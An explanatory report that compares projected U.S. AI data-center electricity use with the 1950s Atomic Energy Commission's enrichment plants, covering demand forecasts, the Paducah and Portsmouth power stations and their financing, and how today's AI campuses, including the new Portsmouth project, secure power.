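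*Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues at EPRI, projects that data centers will use 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, or 9 to 17 percent of American electricity. The projection is based on construction projects and includes cryptocurrency mining, which the Berkeley team leaves out. The low case assumes that companies finish most sites now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning (EPRI 2026). The medium case, 13 percent, assumes that they complete everything under construction, three-quarters of the advanced plans and a tenth of the early ones.

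The IEA's projection is near the bottom of the range. Its 2025 report *Energy demand from AI* projects that American data centers will use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, for a total of roughly 430 TWh.

The forecasts also use different totals for national electricity use. EPRI's 790 TWh is 17 percent of its total, yet the Berkeley team's larger figure of 843 TWh is only 15.3 percent. The Berkeley team took its 2030 total, about 5,500 TWh, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. That total implies that electricity use outside data centers will grow 24 percent in six years, and that total use will grow 5 percent a year.

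Growth that fast would be a sharp break from the recent past. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* reports that national use rose 2.8 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025, and forecasts growth of close to 2 percent a year until 2030. If the IEA's forecast for national use and Smith and colleagues' forecast for data centers are both right, data centers' share in 2030 would be 14 percent instead of the 11.8 percent that the Berkeley team reports. AI alone would account for 7 to 9 percent, depending on which national total is correct.

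Near-term forecasts of electricity use fell in 2026. In August the governor of Texas announced a halt to new data-center development, and the EIA then cut its forecast of the state's load growth in 2027 from 14 percent to 6 percent, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos batirá en 2026 su tercer récord seguido de consumo* (2026). The EIA now expects national use to rise by only 64 TWh in 2027, including 43 TWh in the commercial sector. Data-center use would have to rise by about 160 TWh in two years to reach 464 TWh in 2028.

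The EIA's long-term outlook is even further from the Berkeley forecast. *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (EIA, 2026) projects that servers, excluding cooling and other equipment, will use between 446 and 818 TWh in 2050. The Berkeley forecast implies about 425 TWh for servers in 2030, so server use could reach that level nearly twenty years later in the EIA's outlook.

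Forecasters have mostly been raising their estimates for data centers. EPRI's new range is about 60 percent higher than the one it published in 2024, and a research firm cited in TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) raised its forecast for 2035 by 83 percent in about seven months. Revisions this large suggest that the forecasts are very uncertain. Still, the lowest forecasts for 2030 from the Berkeley team, EPRI and the IEA are all 9 to 10 percent of national electricity, which is about the AEC's share in 1956. The EIA's projections are the main reason to think data centers could take longer to reach that share.

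### One buyer and a whole industry

The AEC, with its 9.6 percent share of national electricity, was a single customer with a handful of large sites. In 1956 it used a sixth of the electricity consumed by American industry. According to the Census Bureau, it used 77 percent as much as the primary metals industry, which includes steel and aluminum, and 45 percent as much as all the country's homes.

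No AI company uses close to the share of national electricity that uranium enrichment took in the 1950s. To match it today, a single buyer would need about 400 TWh a year, an average of 46 GW, which is far more than all American data centers use. OpenAI's estimated 12 TWh a year would be 0.3 percent of the national total even if every chip were in the United States. Ten companies of that size would use less than 3 percent.

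Most of the 5.6 percent powers services such as websites, office software, video and cloud storage, so a federal program limited to frontier compute would use a much smaller share of the nation's electricity than the AEC did, at least at first. If AI sites do use 405 TWh in 2030 and much of that goes to frontier work, the gap would narrow considerably.

Dividing the load among many companies also changes how utilities plan for it. In 1952 the president could approve the AEC's demand in one meeting, and utilities could plan around one customer. Utilities now have to guess which of many competing projects will be built. For this reason, EPRI's low and high scenarios differ by about 400 TWh, nearly seven times what the AEC used in its peak year.

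### Share of growth

A customer with a small share of total demand can still account for much of the new supply a grid needs. Between 1953 and 1956, the AEC's electricity use rose by 46 TWh and the national total by 167 TWh, so the AEC accounted for about 28 percent of the growth.

Two changes in the Census Bureau's statistics in 1955 slightly affect this figure. The Bureau began to classify electricity by what customers used it for instead of by the rate they paid, and to include power that the AEC generated at its own sites. These changes may account for some of the recorded rise between 1954 and 1955. If they accounted for as much as 5 TWh, the AEC's share of growth would still have been 25 percent.

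Data centers now take a larger share of growth in electricity use. They accounted for around half of the rise in American use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. The Berkeley figures also give about half, with data centers adding about 42 TWh in a year when national use rose by 85 to 90 TWh. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the IEA and the Berkeley team estimate data-center use in similar ways.

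For the years to 2030, the IEA again expects data centers to account for about half of the growth in national electricity demand, while Smith and colleagues at Berkeley calculate one-third. The Berkeley team forecasts much more data-center demand than the IEA does, and its share is smaller only because it also assumes very fast growth everywhere else. It expects data centers to add about 415 TWh between 2025 and 2030, while the IEA expects the whole country to add a little more than 420 TWh, so combining the two forecasts would leave almost no growth for other users.

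Data centers account for a larger share of growth in electricity use than the AEC did, but that can simply reflect slow growth elsewhere. Relative to the size of the grid, the AEC required more new supply each year. Its extra 46 TWh equaled 8.8 percent of national electricity use in 1953, or about 2.9 percent a year for three years. Data centers added about 1 percent in 2025, and would add 1.6 percent in 2026 if their use grows by the 68 TWh that the Berkeley team expects.

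### A fast grid and a slow one

Utilities in the 1950s were already expanding quickly. The National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, a chapter on electricity and economic growth, reports that electricity use grew by an average of 8.1 percent a year between 1950 and 1960, a rate that doubles use in about nine years. Households were buying refrigerators, water heaters and televisions, and factories were using more power. Even excluding the AEC's consumption, national use grew by 7.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1956.

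The AEC's demand was a large addition to an expansion that would have happened anyway. All other customers added about 40 TWh a year, so the AEC's consumption in 1956 equaled a year and a half of their growth. If the AEC had cancelled its plants, other customers would have needed that much power before long, though not necessarily in southern Ohio.

Electricity demand is now growing about 2 percent a year, a rate that would double it in 35 years. According to the IEA, that is more than twice the rate of the past decade, and demand across the advanced economies had stagnated for 15 years before it began to rise. Customers other than data centers added about 45 TWh in 2025. At that pace, they would take five years to add as much as data centers already use.

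Grid growth also affects how long a large share lasts. A customer whose power use stays constant loses half its share in nine years on a grid growing 8 percent a year, but only about a sixth on a grid growing 2 percent. The AEC's share would therefore have fallen even if it had not cut its consumption. If data centers reached 10 percent in 2030 and then stopped growing, their share would still be above 8 percent in 2039 with the grid growing 2 percent a year.

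Today's task is bigger in absolute terms. American power companies added 85 to 90 TWh of annual supply in 2025, compared with an average of 56 TWh a year between 1953 and 1956, during the AEC's expansion. But the economy is several times larger than it was in the 1950s, and the skills and factories needed for rapid expansion are harder to find after a long period of low demand for them. A percentage growth rate reflects that scarcity better than a count of terawatt-hours does.

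### Where the load falls

National shares don't show how unevenly both loads are spread across the country. Wartime Oak Ridge used 0.9 percent of the country's electricity, but its lines could take 12 percent of TVA's capacity. The 1950s plants were far bigger. Running for a full year at its 3 GW peak, the Paducah plant in western Kentucky would have used about 26 TWh. That is as much as two average states used in 1956, when the country apart from the AEC used 629 TWh, or about 13 TWh for each of the 48 states.

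The average site in the Harvard-led study is 40 megawatts, so it would take 75 of them to match Paducah. But data centers are concentrated in a few states, and Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa accounted for more than half of the electricity use in that study, The Vanguard USA reports. In Oregon, data centers went from about 3 percent of the state's electricity use in 2015 to about 23 percent in 2025, and they accounted for roughly 96 percent of the growth in electricity sales after 2020, according to analyses that Grist cites.

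Data-center demand could be much more concentrated geographically by 2030. Blanford and colleagues project that data centers will use 39 to 57 percent of Virginia's electricity, and that in their medium case they will use more than 20 percent in eight states. A national figure of 13 percent would combine states where data centers use a small share of the electricity with Virginia, where they may use more than all other customers combined.

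The need for nearby power is probably the closest match between the two periods. Neither the AEC nor the data-center companies could rely on the national grid to absorb their load, because most electricity has to be generated fairly near the customer. The AEC had utilities and TVA build power stations largely for its plants. Data centers in Virginia and Oregon mostly share the grid with other customers, so errors in planning for data centers affect those customers more directly.

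The shares of electricity in the table are based on national totals that exclude line losses. The 2030 column combines forecasts from the Berkeley team, EPRI and the IEA.

| | AEC, 1956 | All U.S. data centers, 2025 | All U.S. data centers, 2030 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in the year | 61 TWh | about 234 TWh | 380–843 TWh |
| Average draw | 6.9 GW | 27 GW | 43–96 GW |
| Share of national electricity | 9.6% (8.8% with line losses) | 5.6% | 9–17% |
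| AI alone | none | 1–2% | 7–9% |
| Share of growth in national use | 28% (1953–56) | about half | one-third to one-half |
| New load per year, relative to the grid | 2.9% (1953–56) | 1.0% | 1.0–1.9% |
| Growth of national electricity use | 8.1% a year (1950s) | 2.1% | 2–5% a year |
| Buyers | one federal agency | many companies | many companies |
| Heaviest local load | Paducah, 3 GW at one site | Oregon, about 23% of state use | Virginia, 39–57% of state use |

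## The power stations built for Paducah and Portsmouth

The AEC owned the enrichment plants but bought their electricity. No utility near Paducah or Portsmouth had enough to spare, so between 1951 and 1956 utilities built four coal-fired stations for the two plants: Shawnee in Kentucky, Joppa in Illinois, Kyger Creek in Ohio and Clifty Creek in Indiana. The federal government owned Shawnee, and private companies owned the other three. The owners of Kyger Creek and Clifty Creek put up less than 5 percent of the money themselves because lenders trusted the AEC's promise to pay.

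### Power first, then land

The AEC began looking for power more than two months before Truman approved the first expansion. On July 31, 1950, its director of production, Walter Williams, wrote to the National Security Resources Board, a federal planning office, asking for places that could power a diffusion plant, were at least 150 miles from Oak Ridge and were hard for Soviet bombers to reach.

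According to History Associates, the Board named eight areas a month later, all in the inland South or the lower Ohio Valley. Each could supply 330 megawatts immediately and had room for 750 to 1,000 megawatts of new generating capacity. The 330 megawatts was slightly more than the lines into wartime Oak Ridge could carry. The new capacity at any one area would have equaled about 2 percent of the country's average electricity use in 1950.

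The Oak Ridge staff then considered only land within those areas that the government already owned. Williams thought this would save as much as six months, since the AEC would not have to buy land or go to court for it. The staff examined nineteen properties and shortlisted three, all Army munitions works. The Army might have needed to reopen the ones in Louisiana and Texas for the Korean War, and the ground at both was too weak for such heavy buildings. The Army had already declared the third, at Paducah, Kentucky, surplus, but only 1,400 acres were left and skilled workers were scarce nearby.

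Choosing the site quickly caused problems. The AEC agreed to move the Army's TNT production equipment to another site, a move the Army expected to cost $26.5 million. Strikes and a housing shortage slowed construction. The AEC had also picked the site before it had a power contract, and Commissioner Keith Glennan later complained that it should have settled both at the same time.

### Two suppliers for Paducah

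The AEC chose Paducah on October 18, 1950, and the same day asked for power proposals from American Gas and Electric, a private holding company, and TVA, which already supplied Oak Ridge. The commissioners rejected the private bid three weeks later because the power would have had to travel too far. TVA offered to build a station with six generating units and to add two units at its existing plant in New Johnsonville, Tennessee.

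Commissioner Thomas Murray voted against TVA's offer. He argued that the AEC was building away from Oak Ridge to gain independent production capacity, and that a plant without its own source of power would defeat that purpose. The other commissioners accepted the offer and postponed deciding where to put the generators.

The AEC eventually split the load, which partly met Murray's objection. Five private utilities formed Electric Energy, Inc., and signed a contract with the AEC on May 4, 1951. *Power Agreement Modification No. 12*, a 1987 revision of that contract, records that the company was to supply 500 of the 1,000 megawatts Paducah then needed.

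TVA built the Shawnee station on the Ohio River about ten miles from Paducah. It authorized the first four units on January 6, 1951, started the first on April 9, 1953, and had all ten running by October 1956, according to TVA's *Shawnee Fossil Plant*. The nine units still in service can deliver 1,206 megawatts, or 134 each. If the units were originally about that size, the first four would have provided about 540 megawatts, close to TVA's half of the Paducah load, and all ten about 1,340. TVA paid for the station from its own funds, which then came from Congress and power sales. TVA attributes the location largely to Alben Barkley, Truman's vice president, who came from Paducah.

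Electric Energy built its station at Joppa, on the Illinois side of the river. The six units entered service between 1953 and 1955, with a combined capacity of about 1,000 megawatts. The company owned the station and the power lines as far as the AEC's substation, and the AEC owned everything beyond it. The utilities behind Electric Energy connected their networks to Joppa to support Paducah during a breakdown and to take any power the AEC didn't need.

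By 1987 at the latest, if unplanned flows of power between the neighboring networks forced Joppa to cut its output, the government still had to pay Electric Energy for the electricity it did not receive, minus the cost of the fuel.

### The race between Shawnee and Joppa

Newspapers and trade journals treated the work as a race, since a federal station and a private one were going up at the same time for the same customer. Electric Energy planned to start generating three months before TVA. But Shawnee's first unit began commercial operation first, two years and three months after construction started. TVA's chairman, Gordon Clapp, told an audience at the University of Chicago that Joppa's smokestacks were "still clean and cold" at that point.

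According to TIME, Clapp also said that Electric Energy had raised its estimate from $126 to $184 per kilowatt of capacity, while TVA had stayed well within its original $147.50. Measured against TVA's figure, the private station went from 15 percent cheaper to 25 percent more expensive. At these rates, ten Shawnee units of 134 megawatts would have cost just under $200 million, and 1,000 megawatts at Joppa about $184 million.

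Clapp had an obvious interest in the result, and TIME printed no reply from the companies. TVA's dates for Shawnee agree with his account of the schedule. But he acknowledged that both builders had missed their original completion dates and had trouble with their workers and with late deliveries from equipment makers.

The comparison is also a poor test of public against private ownership. TVA had been building large steam plants and largely copied Shawnee's design from an earlier one, Widows Creek, while Electric Energy was a new company building its first station. A private utility repeating a familiar design might have done as well as TVA.

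### Choosing a site the AEC could leave

The AEC had more time to choose its third site. Its survey contractor, the engineering firm Stone & Webster, first compared regions on their supply of cheap power and water, and made field visits only after narrowing the list. By December 1951 it had seven areas under consideration. Only the Ohio River Valley had enough spare electricity to run a plant while new power stations were being built, and coal was relatively cheap there.

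Stone & Webster also considered what would happen if the AEC closed the plant or ran it at a lower level. In the Ohio Valley, other industries could easily use any power the AEC gave up, so the AEC would pay much less to cancel its contracts than it would elsewhere. Senator Milton Young of North Dakota wanted a plant that ran on his state's lignite, a low-grade coal. The commissioners turned him down, telling him among other things that the state had no market for the power if the plant shut down.

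The commissioners had learned from Paducah, and they authorized preliminary talks with thirteen power companies in January 1952, seven months before they chose a site. Electricity did not decide which town in the valley got the plant. Louisville and Cincinnati were equally good for electricity, and both ranked ahead of Portsmouth. But Louisville's business and civic groups objected to having an "atomic plant" near the city, and Cincinnati's construction unions demanded double pay for second-shift work, which Williams estimated would add about $64 million. Portsmouth was poor and wanted the jobs, and its unions offered better terms. The AEC chose Portsmouth on August 12, 1952, and this time bought private land.

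### Eleven units on $20 million of equity

The Portsmouth plant needed 1,800 megawatts, more electricity than New York City used, according to TIME. Fifteen utilities agreed to supply it. They and their parent companies created the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) on October 1, 1952, and OVEC signed a 25-year agreement with the AEC two weeks later. American Gas and Electric, which had lost the bid for Paducah, took the largest share, 39.9 percent.

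OVEC built Kyger Creek at Cheshire, Ohio, with five units, and Clifty Creek at Madison, Indiana, with six. It planned for 200 megawatts per unit, or 2,200 in all. The extra 400 megawatts covered breakdowns and line losses and left some power for the utilities. According to OVEC, the stations were the largest that private industry had ever built when they opened. The company expected them to burn 7.5 million tons of coal a year.

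OVEC dates the start of operations at both stations to 1955. The contract set June 1, 1956, as the target for the last unit, less than four years after the signing. The enrichment plant and the power stations had to be built in step, so the contract included a timetable for the AEC's demand. The agency would need 27 megawatts in the summer of 1954, 382 at the start of 1955, 1,174 that December and 1,800 by November 1956. Until enough new units were ready, the utilities would supply up to 465 megawatts from their existing stations. The AEC promised to help the companies get government priority for scarce equipment and materials, and the Korean War made that priority more valuable.

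The AEC paid a high price for the borrowed power: $1.30 a month for each kilowatt of peak demand plus 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or almost 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for a plant running steadily. The basic fuel charge for power from the new stations was only 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

OVEC's owners put in $20 million. To raise the rest, the company proposed to sell $360 million of first mortgage bonds at 3¾ percent and $60 million of notes at 4 percent to banks, insurance companies and pension funds. TIME called it one of the largest private utility financings ever. The $440 million total comes to $200 per kilowatt, more than at Shawnee or Joppa, though it also had to cover hundreds of miles of transmission lines.

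Lenders would not normally lend to a new company with $21 of debt for every dollar of its owners' money, especially one with a single main customer. They lent to OVEC because that customer was the United States government and because of the payments it had promised.

### What the AEC promised the lenders

The AEC's monthly bill from OVEC had two parts. An energy charge covered the coal the stations burned to serve the AEC. A demand charge covered the AEC's share of everything else, including wages, maintenance, most taxes, a return for the shareholders, and interest and repayments on the debt. The AEC owed the demand charge every month, however little electricity it used, an arrangement known as take-or-pay.

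The AEC had to keep paying even if a fire or a strike stopped deliveries. OVEC could also pledge the contract to its lenders as security, so they could rely on a claim to federal payments if they doubted the value of two large power stations in the Ohio Valley.

The contract calculated the debt part of the demand charge as equal payments over 25 years at 3¾ percent interest, or $26 million a year on $420 million. For a load of 1,800 megawatts running day and night, that comes to 0.165 cents per kilowatt-hour, about the same as the cost of the coal. A diffusion plant's steady load suited this arrangement well, because a customer that used half as much electricity from the same capacity would pay twice as much toward the debt per kilowatt-hour.

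The federal government could have borrowed more cheaply. The Treasury paid about 2.7 percent on long-term bonds in 1952, so private borrowing added roughly $4 million a year in interest at first. In return, the government avoided about $440 million in capital spending, which would have added about a tenth to the $4.2 billion expansion program.

The AEC could cancel the contract by giving notice if it no longer needed the power. It would keep paying through the notice period and then owe a cancellation charge equal to a set number of months of a slightly reduced demand charge. That number was 28 if notice came in the first year of full operation, 21 in the fifth, 12 in the eighth and zero from the eleventh on.

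These terms left the utilities that owned OVEC at risk. The debt payments included in 28 months of demand charges come to about $61 million, a seventh of the $420 million borrowed. After ten years of equal payments, OVEC would still owe nearly $300 million, and the AEC could then leave without paying a cancellation charge. The utilities could accept this because national electricity use was growing so fast that their other customers would probably need the power by then. In July 1953 they signed an agreement with OVEC to take whatever power the AEC did not use, which gave the lenders a second source of repayment.

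The AEC initially lacked the authority to promise all this. The 1952 contract limited the AEC's liability for cancellation to $40 million until Congress allowed more, with a target date of August 1, 1953. The AEC accepted the full liability in an amendment dated July 23.

In 1956 the AEC arranged to buy another 150 megawatts from OVEC for three years. According to its minutes, the AEC would have to give 27 months' notice to cancel, because the utilities needed two years to absorb that much power into their networks and the two sides wanted three months to renegotiate the price. The AEC could also send other government plants the power that Portsmouth didn't need. Lewis Strauss, by then the chairman, suggested leaving cancellation charges out of the letter to the congressional committee on atomic energy. The commissioners did so and offered the committee a copy of the contract instead.

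Private financing kept the stations out of federal construction budgets but left the government with a large long-term commitment that was not included in the money Congress appropriated for the enrichment plants.

### The Dixon-Yates dispute

The contracts for Joppa and OVEC were not especially controversial. The next contract caused a political scandal and ended in the Supreme Court, partly because its electricity was not meant for an enrichment plant.

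By 1953 TVA was supplying power to Oak Ridge and about 1,000 megawatts to Paducah, and demand from its other customers was rising fast, especially around Memphis. TVA wanted to build a 450-megawatt station upstream from Memphis at Fulton, Tennessee. Congress had refused to fund one in 1952, and the new president, Dwight Eisenhower, did not want to fund it either. Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* describes Eisenhower telling an AEC official a week after his election that private industry should do as much as it could in economic matters. His budget director, Joseph Dodge, removed the Fulton station from the budget.

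According to the U.S. Court of Claims in *Mississippi Valley Generating Co. v. United States* (1959), Clapp insisted that without the new station, TVA would have to cut its deliveries to the AEC. In December 1953 Dodge suggested that the AEC instead buy 450 megawatts for Paducah from private companies, so that TVA could keep its own power for Memphis and the government would not have to pay for a station. He pointed out that private utilities had already made two such contracts with the AEC.

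At a meeting on January 20, 1954, executives worried that if they built the station near Paducah and the AEC later needed less power, nobody else in the area would buy the surplus. They decided to build near Memphis, about 200 miles away, where there was demand. The AEC would pay for the electricity, but TVA would receive it and sell it to its own customers. Edgar Dixon, who ran the utility group Middle South, thought it would be more logical for TVA to sign the contract. An official at the Bureau of the Budget replied that the government would decide which agency signed.

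The AEC was therefore to use its authority to make long-term contracts on behalf of another federal agency. Supporters wanted to avoid federal capital spending and stop the growth of public power, which they believed taxpayers were subsidizing. Opponents thought the nuclear weapons program was being used as a pretext to bring private companies into TVA's territory. Dixon and his partner, Eugene Yates of the Southern Company, first offered 600 megawatts in February 1954. Government reviewers, including an expert from the Federal Power Commission, thought their cost estimates were too high, and Dixon and Yates submitted a lower-priced offer in April.

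The AEC signed the contract on November 11, 1954, with Mississippi Valley Generating, a new company that Dixon's and Yates's firms had formed. The company was to build the station at West Memphis, Arkansas, across the river from Memphis. After Memphis decided in 1955 to build its own power station and the government no longer needed the electricity, the AEC told the company on July 11 that it was canceling the contract. Little construction had taken place by then.

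Normally the government would then have paid the company's costs. In November, however, the AEC announced that the contract had never been valid because of the role of Adolphe Wenzell, an officer of First Boston, an investment bank that had helped to finance OVEC. In 1953 he had worked without pay for the Bureau of the Budget, studying whether the government subsidized TVA, while First Boston continued to pay his salary. The Bureau called him back in January 1954. Over the following months he advised it on the cost of borrowing for the new station, gave Dixon an estimate of the interest rate, and attended meetings with both sides, even though First Boston could expect to be asked to sell the bonds.

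The company sued, and in 1959 the Court of Claims awarded it nearly $1.9 million. The government appealed. In *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Wenzell had broken the federal conflict-of-interest law and that the government therefore did not have to honor the contract. The vote was six to three, with Justices Harlan, Stewart and Whittaker dissenting, according to Ballotpedia's page on the case.

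The ruling did not question the AEC's right to buy private power, and the Joppa and OVEC contracts continued. But it showed that companies and lenders could not treat a signed federal contract as completely secure, because flaws in how the contract was made could undermine the government's promise to pay. OVEC's lenders had been safer partly because Congress had explicitly authorized the AEC's full liability.

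### Who owned the electricity supply

The figures for Joppa's units and for OVEC's schedule are less firm than those for Shawnee, but the general pattern is clear.

| | Shawnee | Joppa | Kyger Creek and Clifty Creek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | TVA, a federal utility | Electric Energy, owned by private utilities | OVEC, owned by private utilities |
| Enrichment plant served | Paducah | Paducah | Portsmouth |
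| Units and capacity | 10 units, about 1,340 MW | 6 units, about 1,000 MW | 11 units, 2,200 MW planned |
| Authorization or AEC contract | January 1951 | May 1951 | October 1952 |
| First unit | April 1953 | 1953, after Shawnee's | 1955 |
| Last unit | October 1956 | 1955 | June 1956 (target) |
| Cost per kilowatt | under $147.50 | $184 | about $200, with transmission |
| Source of money | federal funds | private companies | $20 million from owners, $420 million borrowed |

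The four stations had a planned capacity of about 4,500 megawatts, and the federal government owned about 30 percent of it. The federal share of the supply to all three enrichment plants was larger because TVA also powered Oak Ridge.

The AEC owned the diffusion plants but not the power stations, for several reasons. Its legal monopoly on enriched uranium did not extend to coal-fired power. Enrichment technology was secret and had no civilian customers in 1952, so a private owner of a diffusion plant would have had no business if the AEC stopped buying. A power station could still sell to anyone connected to the grid. Utilities also already knew how to build and run power stations, and the AEC did not.

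The AEC therefore owned the machinery that nobody else could use, but rented capacity in the power stations because other customers might later want them. Its contract with OVEC gave it no ownership of Kyger Creek or Clifty Creek, even though its payments covered most of the interest and loan repayments while it needed the power. When the federal government ended the agreement in 2003, the utilities kept the stations.

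## How AI data centers get their power

An AI company that wants a gigawatt of power in 2026 has much the same problem the AEC had near Paducah in 1950, because few utilities have that much to spare. The company can wait for a grid connection, burn gas on site or buy the output of a nuclear plant, and large sites often combine these options. Utilities have also begun to charge very large customers special rates, which largely determine who pays for new equipment if the customer leaves.

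Two of the current projects are on the old enrichment sites at Portsmouth and Paducah. They allow an unusually direct comparison with the 1950s because they use the same land and some of the loads are similar.

### Waiting for the grid

Before a utility connects a large customer, it studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load and builds whatever is missing. New high-voltage lines take the longest, because the utility needs land and permits along the whole route. In 2024 Dominion Energy warned developers in Northern Virginia that its largest new customers could wait up to seven years for a connection.

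New power stations wait in a separate queue. Before a station can sell electricity, the regional grid operator has to check how it would affect the lines. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's records, projects that started up in 2023 had typically applied nearly five years earlier, compared with less than two years for projects that started up in 2008. Many were solar and wind farms, so a gas plant may wait less. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states including Ohio, put new applications on hold in 2022 to clear its backlog.

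A site with spare lines avoids much of this. The developer at Portsmouth chose the site partly for its dense network of existing transmission lines (Donaldson, 2026, *Feds announce huge natural gas plant, data center project in southern Ohio*).

Under ordinary rates, a utility adds the cost of new lines to all its customers' bills and recovers the money over several decades. If a data center closes after five years, the other customers pay the remaining cost.

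### Gas turbines on site

A company can avoid most of the wait for grid power by generating its own. In 2024 xAI opened its first data center in Memphis after 122 days of work, by its own count, and ran it partly on mobile gas turbines while waiting for more power from the grid. Engineers call this arrangement "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Permanent versions are now common enough that the City of New Albany, Ohio, explains them to residents in *On-site Natural Gas Generation*. The state's siting board is reviewing a gas plant there for the data-center company EdgeConneX.

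The supply of turbines limits how quickly gas plants can be built. In 2025 the main manufacturers were already selling delivery slots for 2029 and 2030. After the government announced the Portsmouth gas plant in February 2026, Energy Connects' *Japan-Built Gas Plant Touted by Trump Would Be US's Largest* reported that costs were surging and waits still lengthening. Smaller turbines arrive sooner but generally burn more gas per kilowatt-hour. A site without a grid connection also has to buy spare machines to cover breakdowns. Even OVEC, which could draw on the utilities' networks for backup, planned 22 percent more capacity than the Portsmouth enrichment plant needed.

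If the data center closes, whoever owns the turbines takes the loss. Mobile units can move to another site, but a large permanent plant can sell its power elsewhere only if it has a grid connection. Its owner therefore has good reason to join the queue for one anyway.

### Buying from nuclear plants

Nuclear reactors run day and night, which suits a data center's fairly steady load. The quickest deals are with reactors that already operate. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois for 20 years from 2027. Such a contract can begin as soon as the plant's existing arrangements end. It adds almost no electricity to the grid, though it may keep open a reactor that would otherwise have closed.

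Restarting a closed reactor does add electricity, but it takes longer. In September 2024, Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for about 835 megawatts from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019. The owner, Constellation, first aimed to restart it in 2028 and later moved the target to 2027. Constellation has to refurbish the plant and get approval from federal nuclear regulators. Few closed American reactors are in good enough condition to restart, so this route can't supply many data center sites.

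A company that wants to draw power directly from a reactor next to its data center also needs regulators to agree on how much it must pay for the grid. Amazon tried this at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Federal regulators refused to let it expand the arrangement in November 2024, and in June 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner agreed to send the electricity over the grid instead.

If the buyer leaves, the reactor's owner can usually sell the electricity to someone else, but loses the difference between the contract price and the market price. The owner of a restarted reactor must also pay off the refurbishment. The federal government bears some of the financial burden of nuclear expansion too. In September 2026 it announced $4.2 billion for nuclear power in Pennsylvania and Ohio, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $4.2 Billion Investment to Boost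 Nuclear Power* (2026).

### Special rates for large customers

In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulators ordered AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Portsmouth, to create a separate rate for data centers. A new data center of more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it asked for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. A site that asked for 800 megawatts would pay for 680 even when idle. The data center company must also show that it can afford the bill, and must pay an exit fee if it abandons the project.

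This is close to the take-or-pay contract that the AEC signed with OVEC in 1952. The AEC could leave without a charge from the eleventh year, and an Ohio data center can leave after the twelfth. AEP is the renamed American Gas and Electric, OVEC's largest shareholder.

The Ohio rate protects other customers against the cost of lines and substations. It protects them much less against the cost of power stations, because separate companies own most of those in Ohio and sell into a regional market. Rates like this can also speed up connections by discouraging companies from filing requests for sites they may never build. After the Ohio rule, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

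### Portsmouth's second life

The government announced the new Portsmouth project's power plant in February 2026, its data center in March and its customer in August. The AEC had worked in the opposite order, starting with a need for uranium and then looking for power.

In February the Commerce Department described a $33 billion, 9.2 GW gas plant that SB Energy, an American subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank, would operate. It would be the largest in the country. Power Magazine noted that neither the government nor the company had given the plant's layout, route to permits or plan for connecting to the grid. In March the Energy Department added 10 GW of data centers. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would lease about 8 GW, which covers only the computing equipment. Cooling and other losses bring the total to roughly 10 GW.

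**Land.** The US Department of Energy is leasing part of the old site to an SB Energy affiliate (*The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio*, 2026). Much of the campus may be built on adjoining private land. SB Energy holds options to buy farmland to the north and east, and told the state in May that the whole 10 GW complex would go on 1,016 acres there (Forster, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, 2026). SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice to the federal permitting office, lists the private land as 2,700 acres. The company told Forster that it would use both private and federal land and had not settled the layout.

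The company would pay no property tax on the federal site, but the cleanup of radioactive contamination there will continue into the next decade.

The money for the gas plant comes from a trade deal. In a *Memorandum of Understanding* that Japan and the United States signed in September 2025, Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in American projects that the US president selects. Each investment goes into its own company, which the United States or its designees run. The two governments split the cash each company generates equally until Japan has received enough to cover interest and repayment, and after that the United States takes 90 percent.

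If Japan supplied all $33.3 billion and the plant were expected to last at least 20 years, repaying the principal would take about $1.7 billion a year. The United States would collect the same amount, plus a sum equal to the interest, without having put up the capital. These payments depend on the plant earning enough to cover them. The memorandum is not legally binding, and Japan may decline to fund a project, though the U.S. president may then raise tariffs on Japanese exports.

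Who will own the plant is less clear. According to the Energy Department's announcements, SB Energy will build it. But Switchgear Magazine (2026), repeating a Cleveland newspaper's report, quoted a SoftBank spokesperson as saying that Japan was investing while the United States would build and own the plant. The memorandum requires only that the project pass its spare cash upward, so the American-run company could own the plant outright or hold a stake in a business that SB Energy runs.

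If the spokesperson was right, the government would own the power stations and private companies would own the data centers those stations supply, the reverse of the 1950s arrangement.

SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers. It expects no federal financing for them and estimates that the first 800 megawatts will cost $10 billion. OpenAI's lease runs for 20 years according to OpenAI and NVIDIA (2026), though Axios reported 10 years in *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). OpenAI starts paying for each part only when it is finished, so SB Energy and its lenders bear the risk until then.

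Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments for the first 4.25 GW, and has an option on the other 3.75 GW. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* reports that the guarantee also covers transmission costs. The guarantee protects SB Energy's lenders roughly as the AEC's contract protected OVEC's, but it is weaker, because a slump in AI that ruined OpenAI would hurt Nvidia too, while the government's credit never depended on demand for uranium. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the charge that this is circular financing, arguing that OpenAI will pay the lease.

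All of the chips will come from Nvidia, but neither company has made clear who will own them. SB Energy's deal covers "land, power and shell", meaning everything except the computers. OpenAI could buy the chips, or rent them from Nvidia or another company.

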